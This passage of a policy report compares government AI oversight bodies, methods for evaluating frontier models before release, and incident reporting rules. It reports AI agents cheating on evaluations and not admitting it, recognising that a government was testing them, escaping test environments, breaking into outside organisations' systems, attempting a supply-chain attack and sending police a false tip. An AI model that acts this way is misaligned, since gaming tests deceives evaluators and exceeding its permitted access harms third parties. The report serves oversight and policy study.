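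The rest of NIST continues to develop standards and measurement methods. In July it announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and placed it above these agencies. He said its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance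 and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It answers to Trump and Wiles, but its members have powers in their own jobs. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, and Ferguson has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He is therefore investigating companies that the Force is supposed to work with. Those companies may answer the Force's questions more promptly as a result, or their lawyers may become more careful about what they volunteer.

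The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and assigned Michael to build a system for laboratories to report incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

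Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives had signed in September. Cairncross lost his job in November. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton would fill the post temporarily while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director before deciding that a model is covered. For now, Clayton gives that advice while also overseeing the intelligence agencies and chairing the Force. This should make coordination easier but leaves fewer people in a position to disagree.

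### The United Kingdom

UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers, and developers give it access by agreement.

UK AISI nevertheless appears to get more done than CAISI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect because government testers can also report flaws privately. But UK AISI also publishes a good deal of its own work, including the measurements of open-weight models that show how long an adaptation buffer lasts.

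The institute is also close to people who can act on its results. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises British companies on defending their networks. It can therefore pass a finding about a new hacking ability to the people who warn hospitals without waiting for ministers to settle a dispute.

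Much of this depends on developers' goodwill. If a developer refused to let the institute test its next model, or offered access only a few days before release, the institute could complain but could not force the developer to cooperate.

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American centres lack. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the test for "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

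The Commission can request documents from any developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows the Commission to use these powers only from August 2, 2026, so there is little experience of how they work.

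The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then evaluate the model. This gives specialists a formal way to warn officials who have the authority to act, which American researchers lack.

For security officials, the arrangement has two limits. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain matters for the member states. The AI Office is also not an intelligence service, so it may learn that a model can write exploits without knowing which hostile group is trying to use that model. The office is fairly small for a job that covers the whole market. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, many of whom work on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. The office publishes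 guidance and a code of practice, but much of what companies send it stays confidential to protect trade secrets.

### China and South Korea

China's main regulator in this field, the Cyberspace Administration of China, decides whether a chatbot may reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can inspect a service, and the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, but not the assessment results.

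Chinese monitoring mainly concerns what a model tells the public. The national standard for testing generative AI lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a powerful model used only internally could fall outside them. Chinese officials do discuss other dangers, and a framework that a national standards committee issued in 2025 covers loss of control and misuse in making weapons, but only as guidance. In 2025 China also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions without regulatory powers, to represent it in discussions with foreign institutes.

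South Korea divides monitoring between a ministry with investigative powers and a technical institute. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand material and inspect premises if it suspects a violation. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 at a state research laboratory, does the technical work and takes part in international tests.

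### The international network

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

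The network's main joint product is a series of testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether small differences in method changed the results. The second covered several languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. This work is useful because a warning from one country is easier to believe if another country would get the same result. However, the exercises provide little information about who is misusing AI, and the network cannot require members to share urgent findings.

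Agreements between two countries can allow closer cooperation. Britain and the United States, which have a memorandum on sharing research and testing models, produced the Kimi K3 assessment without other countries.

The table compares the bodies. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Body | Mandate | Power to demand information from developers | Budget | Staff | Publishes findings? |
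|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Unclassified tests of US and foreign models | None | $10 million a year; about $15 million with a loan | Under a third of UK AISI's | Stopped during 2026 |
| Rest of NIST (US) | Standards and measurement methods | None | About $45 million for AI | – | Yes |
| NSA (US) | Classified cyber tests; decides which models are covered | None under Order 14409 | Classified | Classified | Shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
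| Treasury (US) | Leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | None under Order 14409 | No new money | – | Coordinates distribution of software fixes |
| CISA (US) | Defends civilian government networks; advises infrastructure operators | None under Order 14409 | No new money | Rebuilding after cuts | Yes, as alerts and directives |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinates federal policy | None of its own | None | Four leaders, plus other members | Has commissioned a risk report |
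| UK AISI | Tests advanced models | None | About $80–90 million | More than three times CAISSI's | Yes |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforces rules for general-purpose models | Yes, backed by large fines | – | More than 125 in 2025 | Guidance; company files mostly confidential |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Registers and inspects public AI services | Yes | – | – | Lists of registered services |
| Science ministry and AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Ministry enforces the law; institute tests | Ministry only, with small fines | – | – | Joint test results |

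### Technical institute or intelligence agency?

An intelligence agency has advantages in judging whether a model is dangerous. The NSA knows which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and how hard it is to break into a defended network, so it can tell whether a model has a useful new ability or only scores well on an artificial test. It can also keep the results secret from attackers.

Secrecy also keeps this information from defenders. A water company without security clearance cannot read a classified assessment, and academics cannot check its methods. Developers may struggle to prepare for a threshold they aren't allowed to see. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems creates an attractive target for hackers.

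Budd's letter supports a larger role for the NSA but asks the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. Britain has a similar arrangement, with a civilian institute that publishes and can consult an intelligence agency. This seems better for monitoring the spread of AI, because most of the people who have to act on a warning work outside government.

### Where to put the testers

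American legislators are considering whether CAISSI should leave NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Transformer reports that some members have also discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, Defense or State. One reason for taking it out of the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a profitable product. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

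The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security secrets, and the Defense Department understands military uses of AI. But each would bring its own interests, and moving CAISSI to either one would disrupt a small staff that has already had several changes of leadership. A law that set out CAISSI's duties would do more than moving it to protect it from a hostile administration, though a president could still choose a compliant director and Congress could still cut the budget.

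UK AISI suggests that a tester can be close to the government and still be credible, at least while ministers want to hear its findings. It has no statute of its own and its technical chief advises the prime minister, yet it continues to publish awkward results.

### One lead body or several?

Spreading the work lets each American agency use what it already knows. The Treasury deals with banks, CISA with utilities, and the NSA with foreign hackers. But nobody is clearly responsible for tracking the risks as a whole, and a developer may have to satisfy several offices with different priorities. In August, Democratic senators complained about unpredictable decisions and opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

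The Super Intelligence Force could fill the missing lead role, but it might also hand part of the job to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business because federal law requires most of them to join. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body, and Microsoft and Amazon have already declined to sign the September accord.

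## How can a government learn what a model can do before its release?

Before officials can test a model, they have to know it exists and decide it is worth testing. UK AISI and CAISI cannot examine every new model closely, so governments use thresholds to pick out the ones that might be dangerous. Some thresholds depend on the computing power used in training, and others on what the finished model can do.

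### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25 operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that such thresholds are appealing because anyone with the right records can measure computing power, a developer knows the figure before training begins, and large amounts require expensive hardware.

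A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, though the two versions would probably be about equally capable. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate an equally capable model below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

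A fixed compute threshold also misses more models as algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a rate for image recognition at which the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months. If language models followed that rate, the computation needed would fall tenfold in about 30 months (9 × log₂ 10). An ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken only 10^25 by April 2026, far below the old American threshold. De Mooy adds that developers can plan a training run to stay just under the limit, or use a little extra training afterwards to change what a model can do. A threshold can also miss small specialised models, since a model that designs proteins may need much less computing power than a chatbot.

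Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold instead. Such a threshold can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exclude a huge one that is not. But testers need a working model, so a developer cannot be sure before training whether the government will want to review it. A capability threshold can also miss a dangerous model if the tests cover the wrong danger (the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities), the testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, or the developer never submits it.

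De Mooy recommends using computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for significant changes after training, and incident reports. This seems better than relying on a computing-power threshold or a capability threshold alone, because the screen is easy to apply and gives developers early notice, and the later checks can catch some of the models it misses.

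### How testers evaluate a model

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI to do harm, what they would attempt and what help they would need. In UK AISI's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, the attacker has already got into a small company's network and faces no active defenders. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, concerns a novice who asks a chatbot questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

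Testers then choose tasks that fit the threat. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many such tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The DualChem benchmark has 600 expert-selected questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 models. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

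The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. A chatbot that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. AISI switches off developers' cyber filters for some tests and gives models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it too.

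Models also need enough time to work. Testers usually limit this time by capping the number of tokens a model can process during a task. UK AISI found that raising these limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A low limit makes tests cheaper and models easier to compare, but it can make a dangerous model look safe.

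A model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. AISI calls such out-of-scope actions cheating, and every model it checked for cheating tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer. US AISI (2024) reviewed transcripts as part of its evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

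A model might also work out that it is being tested and behave differently. UK AISI put the AI agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and took some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This shows that a model could tell when a government is testing it, though not that models hide their abilities during such tests.

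Realistic tests can endanger outsiders. In 2026 UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. Some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environment, but disconnecting every test from the internet may make a model seem less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands.

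Testers compare a model's results with what people can already do. Over two years of testing, AISI found that models came to outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. For hacking, the institute estimates how long each task would take an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

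These human comparisons have weaknesses. UK AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a fairly low token limit. Officials could therefore tell that the model had passed the top of the scale, but not by how much.

Comparing a model with tools that attackers already have shows how much its release would add to the danger. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together after Moonshot had launched the model but before it published the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models produced 20 full exploits on one set of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 produced none, and neither did GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Publishing Kimi K3's weights would therefore have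 given attackers little new help with writing exploits. Network attacks were a greater concern because Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Finally, someone has to judge what the results mean outside the test.

### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its restricted release in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

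The institute also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step, 20-hour simulated attack that it later used to test GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further.

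The model could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the control systems, so UK AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking control systems.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise on "The Last Ones" could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%. But no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, which makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement is real, a government that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one, which has the same name.

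UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could break into a well-defended network, partly because the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The finding is narrow, but it is useful to organizations with weak defenses, such as a hospital that has put off installing security updates.

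### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without permission because the model's weights were public. It ran the model on rented chips in April 2026, after its release, so the evaluation could not give the early warning that a pre-release test can. But CAISI (2026) published its methods and scores in detail, which makes its reasoning easy to check.

The centre used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two used tasks that were not public. The centre chose all nine before seeing any results, so it could not pick the tests on which the Chinese model did badly. To check that it had set up the model properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science exam. The table gives six of the nine results.

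| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
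| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores a model's ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples the model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

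CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The difference shows why governments want their own tests. But CAISI also has an interest in the result, since part of its job is to help American AI compete with China's. It chose its benchmarks in advance, which gives some protection against that bias.

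The eight-month figure measures general ability, and hacking counts for only a fifth of it. A security official would learn more from the hacking score, but CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. UK AISI estimated from its hacking tests that leading open-weight models, including this one, were four to seven months behind. The two institutes used different tasks and token limits, so their estimates are hard to reconcile. An official who has to plan repairs would be safer assuming the shorter lag.

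### The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI

Testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's cooperation. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on previously announced partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, do joint research and run tests in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

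By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials were not blocking releases, although the reviews could influence how and when a model came out. The announcement did not mention Meta or Nvidia, which are also developing frontier models.

The American government can also affect what its allies learn. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give these models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, how early Britain learns what a new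 model can do now depends partly on how quickly American testers finish. Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished American framework leaves open.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The CAISI agreements cover many kinds of risk. Four weeks after the agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and Section 3 of that order created a separate review for cyber capabilities. The section, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

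A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. Government agencies use classified benchmarks to assess the model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

If the model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might be software companies or operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The public may have to wait longer. A developer that used the full 30 days and then gave its partners access for a month would release the model to everyone about 60 days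 after submitting it.

To protect the developer's property, Section 3 also makes government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, nondisclosure and the risk of theft of the model by insiders. These rules matter because a thief who copied the weights from a government computer could end the adaptation buffer before the review finished.

The section ends with a rule that it may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required a licence anyway without a new law or an existing statute to support it, and the order cites neither.

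De Mooy points out that the order does not settle when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

### Should the rules be secret?

The White House finished the framework by its August 2026 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

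Governments have good reasons to keep their tests secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so the government needs questions that no model has seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's private benchmarks fit this argument. A precise public threshold would also let a developer tune a model to score just below it. The NSA's tests might use software flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing those tests would help attackers.

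Those reasons do not apply to procedural rules, such as deadlines or a right of appeal, because a developer cannot train a model to get around them. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its own methods classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

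The advocacy group ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, made a similar request in a September letter, though they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who points out that even at the large companies, most employees have no security clearance.

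The critics have the better case on procedure. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation shows that a government can publish its method and scores without revealing the private questions. The NSA might have to publish less, because a detailed list of what a model can attack would help criminals, but it could still publish the rules.

The choice of trusted partners needs similar openness. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published criteria for selecting them. An electricity company without early access has less time to repair its systems than a rival that has it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also raises concerns about political favouritism. Its hypothetical example is the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee has to wait.

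### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA helps write the test, and its director decides which models pass the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark left out attacks on industrial equipment, a model that was good at them might go undetected because the agency judging the result had also helped write the test.

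The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria that define a trusted partner by what the organisation does.

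The NSA's defenders can reply that the director already has to consult several other officials, and that another review would use up some of the 30 days. The federation accepts that its plan would take time and money but considers both manageable. A more serious weakness is that these centres would work under the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA, so they would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the agency they were checking. They could still find technical errors, especially if they tested the benchmark before any model was waiting for a decision.

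### Can developers refuse?

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The James Madison Institute sees less need for a law compelling developers to take part, noting that the leading ones already share their models voluntarily.

The Center for American Progress doubts that American companies can refuse in practice. It notes that OpenAI agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Seeing that gives a company with government contracts and a large American business good reason to cooperate. Moonshot and DeepSeek have much less reason to cooperate, and the framework gives American testers no early access to their models.

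### What tests before release cannot show

A test applies to one version of a model, so a model that passes on the day of its release might fail the same test a month later. Developers keep updating their products, and users can change an open-weight model through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. One safeguard for open-weight biology models is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI tested this on protein models and found it effective, but fine-tuning could undo it in some cases. CAISI's agreements allow it to retest models after release, but nobody can retest every modified copy on private computers.

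People also combine models with other software. UK AISI uses a simple agent program to measure the trend in models' hacking ability, and it acknowledges that better programs would get more out of the same models. An attacker might add a commercial scanning tool, a database of stolen passwords and a second model to check the first model's work. De Mooy argues that a review should examine such systems as a whole, including which tools they can use and how a failure in one part could spread. This would be hard before release, because most of the combinations do not exist yet. UK AISI has begun to study whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection.

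Even an accurate test of the whole system would not show how people will use it. The 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones" begins with access to the network, whereas a real criminal has to get in, avoid the security staff and find a way to make money. Another attacker may only want to crash the target system, which is easier than taking control of it. Testers also cannot know in advance how many people will attempt attacks, or whether they will target banks or rural hospitals. Evidence of how people use a model appears only after release. UK AISI has looked for some of this evidence by analysing 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform.

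## How does a government find out when an AI system causes harm?

Officials cannot tell from tests before release how much harm a model will do once people use it, so governments also need reports of harm when it happens. These might come from the developer, the victim, a journalist or an employee. Developers usually know the most, because they keep records of what their models did, and incident reporting laws mainly require developers to report. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had such laws for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

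Many of the incidents that became public in 2026 fit these laws badly. While developers were testing AI agents, the agents broke into outside organisations' computers. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and the developers had not yet released some of the models.

### What the laws require

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. An event qualifies if it falls into one of four categories:

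- Someone steals a model's weights, changes them or gets access to them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

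Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York allows 72 hours for reporting, compared with California's 15 days. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must report any "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does for the companies that sign it. According to the law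 firm BCLP, the shortest deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods start when the company learns that its model contributed to the incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
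| What counts | Three kinds of event that cause physical harm or huge damage; one kind of deception by a model | Same as California | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
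| Receiving authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

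An American incident report can be very short. According to the risk-management publisher IRMI, a New York report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. California requires the same information. The European code requires more of the companies that sign it, which must track and document relevant information throughout a model's life and take corrective measures after an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

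Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a separate European duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that these companies will report to national authorities instead of the AI Office. The EU has postponed the duty, which was due to start in August 2026.

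The United States has no federal equivalent. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that Congress had not defined an incident or decided who should investigate one. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The Super Intelligence Force has since assigned Emil Michael to build a reporting system for laboratories, but no law backs the system.

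### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Victim or authority told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | Victims contacted from July 27 | July 30 |
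| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 5 | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | October 9 |

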